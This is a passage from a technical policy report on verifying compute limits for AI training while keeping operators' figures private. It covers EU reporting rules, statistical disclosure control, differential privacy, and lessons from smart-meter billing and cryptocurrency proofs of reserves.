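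The second significant figure in compute reports to the AI Office is less exact than it looks. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate training compute by tracking its chips or by calculating the operations from the model's design, as long as the result is accurate to within 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer must also keep a record of its method, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. If the margin applies to the reported figure, a model reported at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations could have used anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵. Any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ would leave it unclear whether the model had crossed the 10²⁵ threshold.

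### What the EU publishes about data centres

European law already requires data centre operators to report sensitive figures, though on energy and water rather than compute. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Operators send a yearly report to a European database. The European Commission can see every entry, and each member state can see those from its own territory, but both must keep individual entries confidential. The public can see only national and EU-wide aggregates.

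These include the number of data centres in each of five size classes, their total energy and water use, and average efficiency. The top class starts at 10 megawatts, so an 11-megawatt site and a 1,000-megawatt AI campus fall in the same class.

The regulation protects individual data centres' figures better in national averages than in national totals. A country's average for one type or size of data centre can appear only if at least three centres contribute to it. The country's total energy use has no such minimum, so if only one centre reports, the total is that centre's energy use. The minimum for averages counts data centres, not companies, so three sites with the same owner would satisfy it.

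In September 2026 the Commission announced public labels for individual data centres. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The labels would grade each centre's power usage effectiveness, which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9). The first labels are due by 15 August 2027 and would not show a centre's total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The ratio does not indicate a centre's size, so a 5-megawatt centre and a 500-megawatt one could both get an A.

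Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that these grades conceal what residents need to know, such as how much water a centre uses. The journalists have filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* that the confidentiality rule came almost word for word from Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. A compute agreement could have the same problem if the operators chose the bins. For example, an AI company might willingly publish the efficiency of its chips, but that would not show whether it had kept to a limit on their use.

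Despite the promise of confidentiality, only 36 per cent of the data centres concerned report, according to Bug's *Američke tehnološke tvrtke lobiranjem izborile tajnost emisija podatkovnih centara u EU-u*, which relays an investigation published in the Guardian. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, says many have withheld some or all of the required data because they consider it a business secret.

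The scheme also does not guarantee that the reported figures are accurate. The March 2026 draft of the new rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), leaves certification or auditing of the data as an option for a review due by March 2029. It exempts data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection. Two rival states could not include such an exemption in a compute agreement, because secret military runs are among the things they would most want to detect.

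### Totals dominated by one firm

Requiring a minimum number of contributors gives little protection if one is much larger than the rest. Suppose a country has three data centres of the same type, one using 500 megawatts and the others 2 megawatts each. The European rules would allow the country to publish the centres' average efficiency. But the average is weighted by energy use, so the large centre would have 99 per cent of the weight.

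Statistical agencies face this problem when they publish totals for industries with few firms. Many use a dominance rule, under which they withhold a total if the largest n firms account for more than k per cent of it. Another common test, the p-per-cent rule, considers what the second-largest firm could learn about the largest. It can subtract its own figure from the total and treat the rest as an upper bound on its rival's. The agency withholds the total if

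total − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the figures for the largest and second-largest firms.

Operators A, B and C from the earlier example used 40, 25 and 10 units, or 75 in total. The two largest account for 87 per cent, so a dominance rule with n = 2 and k = 85 would withhold the total. If the total were published, B could subtract its own use and work out that A used at most 50 units, which is 25 per cent too high. Under the other rule, an agency with p set to 10 would therefore publish the total, while one with p set to 30 would withhold it. If C used only 1 unit, B's upper limit for A would be 41, and both agencies would withhold the total.

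Withholding one figure is often not enough to keep it secret. If an agency publishes the national total and the totals for every region except one, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction, so the agency has to withhold a second region's total.

An agency can leave a table cell blank, but a blank would not let a verifier check whether a limit was kept. The operators could instead publish a bin and apply the p-per-cent test to its upper edge. If the three reported "51 to 100", B could conclude only that A used at most 75 units, which is 88 per cent above A's actual use.

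### Publishing shares of compute by purpose

A company could also publish how it divides its compute between different kinds of work, without giving the total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies do this every two weeks so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. Their proposal has four steps:

1. *Logging.* The company records the chip-hours of every workload, with the user, type of chip and time. For research jobs it also records the code, the datasets and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
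2. *Classification.* The company converts all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as the work of an H100. AI systems and staff then sort the workloads into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. The company estimates its idle compute separately.
3. *Disclosure.* It publishes the shares, the method, the conversion rates between chips and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
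4. *Audit.* An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one of their examples, capabilities research and development takes 64 per cent of the compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent goes to customer answers that the company later uses for training. Safeguards and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

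The proposal protects the logs from the public but not from the auditor. The shares also hide the size of the company's fleet, unless a reader can estimate it from chip purchases or power use. But with 26 reports a year, a sudden rise in the capabilities share could reveal when a large project began.

Classification is the hardest step to verify. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that this category is hard to define precisely and has many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little, as long as nobody can advance capabilities much using compute that falls outside the category.

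The sample of 30 projects gives outsiders some check on the labels. If mislabelled projects used 10 per cent of the compute in that category, a sample weighted by compute would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one, falling to 45 per cent if they used 2 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen expect that companies under pressure to slow down will try to cheat, and say that the basic method could not withstand this. They estimate that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, but have not measured this. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities might really be using 26 per cent. For 100,000 chips running at full speed for 30 days, the difference is 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for an undeclared run above the European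 threshold. The method therefore suits a limit on a company's overall pace better than a limit on each run.

Cryptography could replace part of the audit. If S is the hidden total of busy hours and Sc the hidden number spent on capabilities work, then capabilities work is at most 20 per cent of the total when S − 5 × Sc ≥ 0. The operator can prove this with one range check on commitments to the two numbers. With 90 busy hours in total and 15 for capabilities, the result is 90 − 75 = 15, so the proof succeeds. With 20 for capabilities, the result is −10, so the proof fails. Someone would still have to verify that the company had labelled the hours correctly.

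### Hiding a contributor with random noise

An operator can also publish a single figure with random noise added. Differential privacy sets the amount of noise by limiting how much any one contributor, such as a chip, a job or a whole company, can affect the published result. Take any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one contributor's data. For every set of possible reports R,

P(report in R, given D) ≤ eᵉᵖˢⁱˡᵒⁿ × P(report in R, given D′)

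Epsilon measures the loss of privacy. With epsilon at 1, no report can be more than 2.72 times as likely under one set of data as under the other. A rival that thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a particular job had run could become at most 73 per cent sure after seeing the report. That limit is 52.5 per cent with epsilon at 0.1 and almost 100 per cent with epsilon at 10.

The amount of noise also depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one contributor can change the true total. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative and becomes less likely the further it is from zero. Its spread is set by a number called the scale, b:

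b = sensitivity ÷ epsilon

The probability of noise of size x is proportional to exp(−|x| ÷ b), where b is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. Changing one contributor's data moves the true total by at most the sensitivity, so it changes the probability of any particular report by a factor of at most exp(sensitivity ÷ b), which is eᵉᵖˢⁱˡᵒⁿ.

This arithmetic makes it impractical to hide an operator's entire contribution when there are only a few operators. If the largest could account for 40 per cent of the total, the sensitivity is 40 per cent of the total, and so is the noise scale when epsilon is 1. The noise would then exceed 40 per cent of the total, in either direction, 37 per cent of the time.

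If the true total is below the limit by a margin m, the chance that the noise pushes the report over the limit is

½ × exp(−m ÷ b)

The formula also gives the chance that a total m above the limit will appear to be within it. Suppose the operators may use 100 units between them and no single operator can use more than 40, so b is 40. If they used 90, the reported total would exceed the limit 39 per cent of the time. If they used 140, it would fall below the limit 18 per cent of the time. If they used none, it would still exceed the limit 4 per cent of the time.

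Setting epsilon to 10 would reduce the noise scale to 4 units and the chance of a false alarm at 90 units to 4 per cent, but the noise would then barely hide anything.

Noise works much better for small contributors. The next table assumes a total of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the most that 100,000 chips could do in 30 days, and sets epsilon to 1. The last column shows how far below the limit the true total must be to keep the chance of a false alarm at 1 per cent.

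| What the noise hides | Sensitivity (operations) | Noise scale, as a share of the total | Margin needed, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 0.001% | 0.004% |
| A job of up to 10²³ operations | 10²³ | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| A job of up to 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ | 3.9% | 15% |
| An operator with up to 40% of the total | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 40% | 156% |

A cloud company could therefore hide an ordinary customer's job with almost no loss of accuracy, but hiding a run at the European threshold would require a margin of 15 per cent. Noise that hides one chip does not hide a job on many chips, because the privacy loss grows with the number of chips. If epsilon is 1 for each chip, epsilon for a job on ten chips could be as high as 10.

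A yearly compute total also has none of the fine detail that led McDougall and colleagues to reject noise for Penrose.

Repeated reports also weaken privacy. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so 26 fortnightly reports, each with an epsilon of 1, have a combined epsilon of 26. If an operator's usage stayed the same all year, a rival could average the 26 reports and reduce the typical error by a factor of about five. To keep the combined epsilon at 1, each report would need 26 times as much noise. More careful accounting lets the privacy loss grow more slowly but adds a small chance that the guarantee fails, and no method allows unlimited reports about the same activity.

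### Noise that the operator cannot choose

An operator that adds its own noise can also use it to cheat. If it used 120 units under a limit of 100, it could publish 90 and claim that the noise happened to be −30. The verifier could not disprove this, because the noise has to stay secret to protect the total.

The operator and the verifier can prevent this by generating the noise together from coin flips:

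1. The operator commits to a list of hidden random bits and proves that each is 0 or 1.
2. The verifier then publishes its own list of random bits.
3. Each pair of bits produces one coin flip, which counts as heads if the two bits differ.
4. The noise is the number of heads minus half the number of flips.

For example, the operator commits to 1, 0, 1, 1 and the verifier publishes 0, 1, 0, 1. The first three pairs differ, so there are three heads and the noise is 3 − 2 = 1. An operator with a hidden total of 90 has to publish 91.

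The verifier can check the result without seeing either the total or the noise. The outcome of each flip is the operator's hidden bit if the verifier's bit is 0, and 1 minus the hidden bit if the verifier's bit is 1. With commitments that allow arithmetic, anyone can combine the operator's commitments into a single commitment to the total plus the number of heads. The operator opens the combined commitment to show 93, and the verifier subtracts 2.

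The flips are fair if either side chose its bits at random. The operator committed to its bits before seeing the verifier's, and the verifier doesn't know the operator's bits, so neither can steer the result. With 400 flips, the noise is typically about 10 units. It follows a bell curve instead of a Laplace distribution, and its privacy guarantee allows a tiny chance of failure.

An operator that knows the noise can subtract it, so this method hides the operator's total only from outsiders. When several operators compute a joint total, two independent servers can each add noise in the same way. Neither server could then remove all the noise, which would typically be about 1.4 times as large as with one server.

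The operator also learns the outcome before the verifier does. If it had used 110 units under a limit of 100, the noise from 400 flips would bring the report down to 100 or less about 17 per cent of the time. If it could blame a technical fault and get new flips whenever the noise was unfavourable, it would have an 85 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts. The agreement therefore has to allow only one set of flips per period and count a missing report as over the limit.

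## Smart electricity meters: private billing and private totals

Around 2010, researchers developed closely related techniques for household electricity. A smart meter records consumption every few minutes to half an hour. The supplier uses the readings to charge different prices at different times of day, and the grid operator uses them to calculate totals for streets or districts. The readings can also reveal when a particular family gets up, which neither the supplier nor the operator needs to know.

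Smart-meter readings can reveal morning showers, hours of television and whether anyone is at home, as Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2010) point out in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*. Such privacy concerns led the Dutch Senate to block two smart-meter bills in 2009. Defend (2015) reports in *Lessons Learned from Implementing Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Smart Meters* that grid operators had to halt their roll-out and lost millions.

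### A bill that the supplier can check

Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, keep the meter simple and leave the billing to a device that the household chooses. For a tariff that depends only on the time of day, their protocol has five steps:

1. The meter commits to each reading v in the form that allows arithmetic, gᵛ × hʳ. It numbers the commitments and signs them.
2. It gives the household the readings, the random numbers r and the signatures.
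3. The household's device multiplies each reading by the price for that interval and adds up the results to get the bill. It does the same with the random numbers.
4. It sends the supplier the bill, the combined random number and the signed commitments, but not the readings.
5. The supplier raises each commitment to the power of its price and multiplies the results. This should give a commitment to the claimed bill.

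The last step works because raising a commitment to the power of 3 triples the number hidden inside it. The numbering stops a household from leaving out the readings from an expensive evening.

Suppose electricity costs 10 pence a unit off-peak and 30 pence in the evening, or 1 and 3 in tens of pence. In a toy version, g is 4, h is 9 and every result is the remainder after division by 107.

| Interval | Reading | Random number | Signed commitment | Price | Reading × price | Random number × price |
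|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Evening | 4 | 4 | 37 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Late evening | 3 | 6 | 27 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | | | | 17 | 23 |

The device sends the bill, 17 (£1.70), with the number 23 and the three commitments. The supplier computes 81 × 37³ × 27 and 4¹⁷ × 9²³. Both leave 48, so it accepts the bill. If the device had claimed £1.40, the second calculation would have been 4¹⁴ × 9²³, which leaves 81, and the supplier would have rejected the bill. The supplier can't tell how the household used its electricity, because readings of 2, 5 and 0 would cost the same.

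Jawurek and colleagues use almost the same arithmetic but put the calculation in a small box, such as a router, between the meter and the supplier. The box removes the readings from the meter's messages and adds the bill. The supplier doesn't have to trust the box, since a wrong bill would fail the check. They estimated that one computer running their Java prototype could verify about 25,000 households a day, so verifying a million in a day would take 40 computers.

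Rial and Danezis's code was faster, verifying about 28,000 readings a second on one processor core at the higher of their two security settings. They calculated that one core could check three weeks of half-hourly readings from all 27 million British homes in about 12 days. Proving a week's bill in a web browser took 190 milliseconds.

The same method would suit chips that signed commitments. At 28,000 readings a second, one core could check the 216 million hourly readings from the earlier example of 100,000 chips in about two hours. Proving the chips' signatures in zero knowledge would take about 3,600 core-hours. The commitments would take up about 54 GB in Rial and Danezis's format, or about 4 GB with the elliptic-curve version they estimated. The operator would still have to add the range checks.

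### Tariffs that depend on the usage itself

Some tariffs charge more per unit once a household uses more than a certain amount. In one of Rial and Danezis's examples, the first three units cost 2 each, the next four cost 5 each and any others cost 8 each, so nine units cost 6 + 20 + 16 = 42. Telling the supplier which rate applied would reveal the range that the reading falls in.

To avoid this, the supplier signs each line of its tariff. The household then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a signed line whose range contains the hidden reading, and that the price follows from that line. At the higher security setting, verification slowed from 28,000 readings a second to 11. The proof for 1,000 readings grew from about 250 KB to more than 10 MB.

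Most compute limits could avoid the slower proof. If a chip keeps a separate counter for each number format, the verifier knows which weight applies to each commitment, just as an electricity supplier knows the evening price. But a rule that gave extra weight to large jobs would need the slower proof, because the weight would depend on hidden information.

In a later paper, Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss make the proofs for such tariffs more efficient. They also let one meter report to several users and one user collect readings from several meters. Cloud companies would need both features, because a customer may rent thousands of chips that others use the following week.

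### Who chooses the random numbers

The fast protocol depends on the meter's random numbers being unpredictable. Electricity suppliers often provide the meters, and Rial and Danezis warn that a supplier could plant the random number generator's seed before installation. It could then calculate every r and try possible readings until one fitted. In the toy example, a supplier that knew the evening's random number was 4 would try 4ᵛ × 9⁴ for v = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reach 37 at v = 4.

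The remedy is for the meter to sign the plain readings. The household then commits to them using its own random numbers and proves in zero knowledge that the commitments match the signed readings. A threshold proof that keeps the chips' signatures private works the same way.

In a compute agreement, the choice between the two designs therefore depends partly on who made the chips. An operator whose chips come from a company in a rival state has good reason to prefer the slower design.

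### Totals for a neighbourhood

Grid operators compare the total from household meters with a meter at the local substation. A gap can point to theft or, in gas and water networks, a leak. *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, by Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, describes how to compute the household total with pairwise masks like those described earlier. A masked reading is four bytes, the same size as an ordinary one.

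In another version of their protocol, the aggregator receives the total in a form that it cannot read directly but can check guesses against. It tries values close to the substation meter's measurement until one matches, and raises an alarm if none does.

A household that opts out can have less privacy than its neighbours. If the substation measures 500 units and the participating homes add up to 488, the one home outside the scheme must have used about 12. An operator that refused to join a private compute total would face the same problem if the verifier knew the national total from another source.

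*Smart Meter Aggregation via Secret-Sharing* (Danezis, Fournet and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that splits each reading between a few independent authorities. The prototype can also compute functions more complicated than a sum. The prototype needs a trusted party to prepare random material in advance, but that party never handles private readings.

### Tests on real meters

In the most realistic test, described in *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*, Defend and Kursawe put Kursawe and colleagues' masking protocol on 100 production Elster meters in a laboratory run by the Dutch grid company Alliander. They timed the steps on the meter itself.

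| Task | Group of 3 meters | Group of 50 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Create a meter's key pair | 125 ms | 127 ms |
| Set up the group's shared keys | 0.36 s | 9.1 s |
| Mask one reading | 5 ms | 97 ms |

Masking readings in a group of 50 meters raised the average processor load from 30.02 to 30.11 per cent. Ordinary tasks took up to 400 milliseconds of every second, which left enough time to mask readings in groups of up to about 300 meters.

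Communication took much longer than the cryptography. Collecting six masked readings from each of 50 meters took about four and a half minutes, nearly all of it in the cable connection and the utility's central software. Defend and Kursawe did not report how long the system took to collect ordinary readings, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the protocol. Many installed meters communicate by radio or power line, which can be far slower than the cable used in the test.

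The test also left open the problem of missing reports, which leave masks in the total. Hoepman (2017) wrote that existing protocols could not handle crashes at arbitrary moments, which do happen in practice, and proposed one that tolerates a fixed maximum number of crashes. Eibl, Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Küpçü (2021), in *AggFT*, still found that aggregation protocols worked poorly when meters or network links failed. Missing reports would be a bigger problem if thousands of chips masked their own readings, because some would fail every week, than for a total across a few operators, which could repeat a failed calculation the same day.

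### What noise costs

Even a correct bill can reveal too much. *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates* (Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial) gives an example close to compute metering. A company installs 10,000 processors inside an intelligence agency and charges 12 cents per processor-hour. The agency does not want its adversaries to learn from the bill how hard it worked on a particular day.

The proposed solution is for the agency to add a random amount to each bill that always increases it. Running every processor all year would cost $10.5 million. The table gives the average extra payment per year when epsilon, the measure of privacy loss, is 0.1.

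| What the noise hides | One bill a year | Monthly bills |
|---|---|---|
| Any one hour | $12,000 | $144,000 |
| Any one day | $288,000 | $3.5 million |
| Any one week | $2.0 million | More than paying for full use |

Danezis and colleagues also designed a protocol that keeps a hidden record of the true cost, so the agency can reclaim some of the overpayment later. The supplier sees only that the money paid so far covers the usage.

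Noise that can only raise a bill gives weaker privacy than the standard kind. Suppose the agency was idle for one hour and an adversary knew all its other usage. With epsilon at 0.1, about one bill in ten would be low enough to prove that the agency had not been at full capacity in that hour.

For a compute limit, upward noise has the advantage that an operator could not use it to publish a figure below its true usage. But the noise would use up part of the operator's allowance. Hiding any one week in a yearly total would add, on average, 19 per cent of the fleet's yearly capacity.

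In *DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012), each meter adds a small share of noise to its reading and encrypts the result, so the supplier can read only a noisy total for the neighbourhood. In the paper's example, three households use 300, 100 and 50 units in one interval and 300, 400 and 150 in the next. Protecting both intervals with epsilon at 0.5 requires noise with a scale of 1,200, far more than the true totals of 450 and 850.

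Larger groups lose much less accuracy. For 1,000 households with the same average use as in the first interval, the same noise would cause an average error of 0.8 per cent. Protecting a whole day of half-hourly readings would take 24 times as much noise, for an error of about 19 per cent. A handful of chip operators would have the same accuracy problem as the three households.

Hale, Barooah and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Smart Metering*, studied how noise affects both grid analysis and customers' bills. They set bounds on how far a bill could differ from its true value and tested the method in simulations with real power-usage data.

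### What utilities adopted instead

Kursawe and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Britain was considering a trusted party to collect and add up all the raw readings. Britain settled mainly on access rules. Under its 2012 framework, suppliers could collect monthly readings for billing, daily readings unless the household objected, and half-hourly readings only with the household's consent. The Netherlands passed a revised law in 2011 that let households refuse a smart meter or have its remote readings switched off.

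Germany relied on certified hardware. Its federal security agency, the BSI, specified a home gateway that controls which readings leave the home and who receives them. The gateway can also add up the consumption for each price band and send only those totals. The supplier therefore trusts the certified gateway, whereas Rial and Danezis's protocol would let the supplier check the bill.

Defend and Kursawe thought private aggregation could at best become an optional part of a standard, because too many business processes needed individual readings. The German gateway would also have made it harder to introduce, because the gateway had to interpret the data it passed on. Masking would therefore have had to happen inside the gateway, which would have complicated its certification.

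Cost and existing standards limited the choice of protocol. Utilities buy meters by the million and want them cheap, so the meters have little spare memory. Defend and Kursawe had a more flexible protocol working on a meter, but they chose the simplest one because it left the format of the readings unchanged. They also had private billing running on a single meter, but left it out of the larger test because it would have required major changes to the meters' communication software and because they struggled to find a use for it that would persuade the industry.

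The researchers spent more time on persuasion than on the tests. Some people they met had read about fully homomorphic encryption, which needed gigabytes of keys, and assumed that the masking protocol did too. The researchers made progress when they began to explain the protocol with Lego bricks.

Incentives probably mattered as well. Rial and Danezis note that utilities supply the meters but gain little from protecting their customers' privacy, and that the bodies that certify meters have no established expertise in privacy.

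As of January 2015, Defend listed feasibility tests, the 100-meter trial and a contribution to standards work, but no roll-out. A limited search found no later field trial of these protocols, and no smart-meter standard from 2024 to 2026 that includes them.

### Which lessons apply to AI chips

| | Household electricity | AI chips | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic | Reading × price, summed | Counter × weight, summed | Yes |
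| Control of the meter | The utility installs a sealed meter | The operator controls the machine around the chip | No |
| Independent check | A substation meter measures the same electricity | Site power gives only a rough idea of the operations | Only partly |
| Size of the group | Hundreds or thousands of homes | A few operators | No |
| Result | A bill that the supplier has to know | Whether the total is under a limit | Only partly |
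| Demand for privacy | Households, which don't choose the meter | Operators, which buy the chips | Adoption may be easier |

The biggest difference between electricity meters and AI chips is control of the meter. Rial and Danezis call a meter's signing key "low-value" because stealing one affects no other meter. Kursawe and colleagues say people commonly bypass their meters physically, but each theft is small and the substation meter can reveal it. A chip operator that learned to extract one key could do the same to the rest of its fleet and hide a whole training run. Electricity metering therefore provides little evidence about whether a chip's counter would resist tampering by a determined owner.

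Jawurek and colleagues suggest checking only a random selection of bills to save computing time. Electricity suppliers can tolerate some mistakes because they can correct an error on the next bill. In a compute agreement, the verifier would have to check every report, which is easy with so few operators, because nobody can undo a training run that exceeded the limit.

Some of the threats to households apply to operators too. Defend and Kursawe warn that a grid company could expose one home by filling that home's group with "ghost" meters, a form of the Sybil attack described earlier. It could also send a firmware update that switches off the privacy features. In a compute agreement, both sides would have to approve the list of participants and every change to the chips' metering firmware.

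Defend advises including all the required properties from the start, because later changes are hard. This advice applies strongly to chips. Millions of electricity meters were already in production when researchers tried to add cryptography to them. AI chips still need trustworthy meters, so designers could include signed commitments from the start.

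## Cryptocurrency exchanges: private proofs of reserves

The smart-meter protocols apparently never got past small trials, but cryptocurrency exchanges now publish similar proofs every month, some covering tens of millions of accounts. The exchanges began doing this after FTX, a large exchange, failed in November 2022.

An exchange usually keeps its customers' coins in a few large pooled accounts, so a customer's balance is only an entry in the exchange's database. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) explains that pooling lets an exchange store most coins offline and settle trades by changing its own records. It also lets an exchange that has lost coins hide the loss until customers try to withdraw more than it has left. Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, collapsed after losing more than $450 million of its customers' assets. FTX allegedly misappropriated billions of dollars,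 according to Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency*. Within days of FTX's failure, the head of Binance, the world's largest exchange, promised to restore trust with "proof of reserves" and met some scepticism, according to *Binance says ‘proof of reserves’ can restore trust in the crypto industry* (Schwartz, 2022).

A full proof of reserves combines a proof of liabilities, which shows how much the exchange owes its customers, with a proof of assets, which shows how many coins it controls. The proof of liabilities is more like proving a compute total, because an exchange in trouble wants to understate what it owes, just as an operator near its limit wants to understate its usage.

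### A tree that adds up balances

Greg Maxwell proposed the basic method in 2013, according to a CITP summary of *Provisions* by one of the paper's co-authors. The exchange builds a Merkle tree with one leaf per customer. Each leaf contains the customer's balance and a hash of that balance together with the customer's ID and a random number. Each higher node contains the sum of the two balances below it and a hash that joins them, so the root, which the exchange publishes, contains the total that the exchange owes.

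Suppose an exchange owes 40 coins to Alice, 25 to Bob and 20 to Carol, but has only 70 coins left. It invents a fourth customer, Dave, with a balance of −15.

| Node | Honest tree | Tree with a negative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40 | 40 |
| Bob | 25 | 25 |
| Carol | 20 | 20 |
| Dave (invented) | 0 | −15 |
| Alice + Bob | 65 | 65 |
| Carol + Dave | 20 | 5 |
| Root | 85 | 70 |

To let Alice check her balance, the exchange sends her the random number from her leaf, Bob's node, and the node for Carol and Dave. She recomputes her leaf, adds Bob's 25 to get 65, adds 5 to get 70, and checks that the total and the hash match the published root. Both match, and Bob's check passes too. Only Carol can see the problem, because the exchange has to send her Dave's node, which contains the −15. If she never checks, the exchange appears to have enough coins. Giving Dave a balance of −30 would have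 been riskier for the exchange, because the node for Carol and Dave would contain −10, and Alice and Bob would also notice.

Each node's hash must cover the two balances below it separately, or the exchange can understate what it owes. In the version that Dagher and colleagues describe, the hash covers only the combined sum and the hashes below it. If Alice has 40 and Bob has 25, the exchange could record 40 for the two together, tell Alice that Bob has nothing and tell Bob that Alice has 15. Both would get a sum of 40 and the correct hash, since neither can open the other's leaf.

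Maxwell's tree also shows Alice the exact balance of Bob, her neighbour in the tree, though not that it belongs to him. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a proposal for a more private version, points out that someone who opened many accounts could see many neighbours' balances and match them with public transfers. The root discloses the exchange's total customer balance, and a series of roots discloses each change in it. Exchanges cited these risks as their reason for relying on trusted auditors instead.

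In November 2022, Binance tried to protect its customers' privacy by putting only hashes of their holdings in the leaves of its first tree. The company acknowledged in its own technical write-up that the root therefore no longer contained a total, and that the exchange could have hidden a negative balance under a fake account. In the example, even Carol would not have seen Dave's −15. The remedy is a zero-knowledge proof that no account is negative. This proof uses the same range check as a threshold proof over chip counters.

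### Provisions

Dagher and colleagues had already designed a system that hides the balances, the total and the exchange's own accounts. It replaces the tree with a list of commitments, one per customer, in the form that allows arithmetic on hidden values. To show that no balance is negative, the exchange proves that each one fits into 51 binary digits, enough for any possible bitcoin balance. Multiplying the commitments together gives a commitment to the total owed. The exchange gives each customer the information needed to check their own commitment, which takes less than 10 milliseconds.

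The proof of assets relies on bitcoin's public ledger, which shows how many coins each public key controls but not who holds the matching private key. The exchange picks a large set of public keys, only some of which are its own. For each key, it commits to either the key's balance or zero, and it proves that it knows the private key wherever it committed to the balance. If four keys control 50, 30, 70 and 20 coins and the exchange owns the first and last, the hidden numbers are 50, 0, 0 and 20. They total 70, and outsiders can't tell which keys contributed.

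The exchange then proves that its assets minus its liabilities are not negative. If it holds 70 coins and owes 85, the difference is −15 and the proof fails.

Dagher and colleagues tested a Java prototype on one server, with up to 2 million customers and 500,000 public keys. A complete proof took a few hours to generate and was less than 20 GB, or at most about 10 KB per customer. Most of this was for the liabilities, because every customer needs a separate range proof. Checking the whole proof takes about as long as making it, so most customers would check only their own balance and leave the rest to someone else.

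Two exchanges could still count the same coins. An extension to Provisions makes each exchange publish a tag for every key it controls, much like the one-time tags that would stop an anonymous chip from reporting twice. If two exchanges use the same key, the same tag appears in both lists. All the exchanges have to base their proofs on the same moment in the ledger, since otherwise they could move the coins to a new key between proofs. The extension makes the proof of assets about 80 per cent larger and reveals how many keys each exchange controls.

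Exchanges usually keep their private keys offline. Some keep them in security hardware that can make only complete ECDSA signatures, so it can't do the calculation Provisions needs. Lehmann and Zacharakis faced the same restriction with phones. Provisions also excludes bitcoin accounts that need several signatures or whose public keys are not yet visible. The large exchanges that adopted zero-knowledge proofs after FTX collapsed used them for liabilities and left their wallet addresses public.

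### What the exchanges deployed

Binance added zero-knowledge proofs to its reports in February 2023. For every account, the circuit checks that the customer's assets and debts are included in the published totals, that the account's net value is not negative, and that adding the account changes the Merkle root correctly. The rule has to use net value because customers can borrow one coin against another. In Binance's example, Alice owns 11,000 dollar-linked coins and owes one BNB coin worth 1,000 of them, so her BNB balance is −1 but her net value is 10,000.

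At launch, Binance split its customers into batches of 864. One batch took about 110 seconds to prove on a 32-core server and less than a millisecond to verify. The whole job took 1,000 servers two hours and cost about $1,000. At that speed, the servers could cover about 56 million accounts, for about two-thousandths of a cent each. Binance later made the batch size depend on how many kinds of coin the customers hold, according to its published code, *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency* (2023).

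OKX, another large exchange, began publishing reports in November 2022 and added hash-based proofs in April 2023. OKX's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes a second version that uses recursion. One circuit adds up 1,024 accounts, and another merges 64 proofs into one. Three rounds of merging would cover 268 million accounts. The second version takes three hours on one 10-core machine, down from 36 hours on nine 64-core machines, partly because OKX switched to a faster proof system. The final proof shrank from about 1.2 GB to 500 KB.

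| Exchange | Users, by its own count | Liabilities check | Published since | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Tens of millions | Zero-knowledge proofs in batches | November 2022 | Monthly report for October 2026 |
| OKX | Over 50 million in 2023 | One merged zero-knowledge proof | November 2022 | 46th monthly report, August 2026 |
| MEXC | Over 40 million | Merkle tree and outside auditor | February 2023 | Report for November 2026 |

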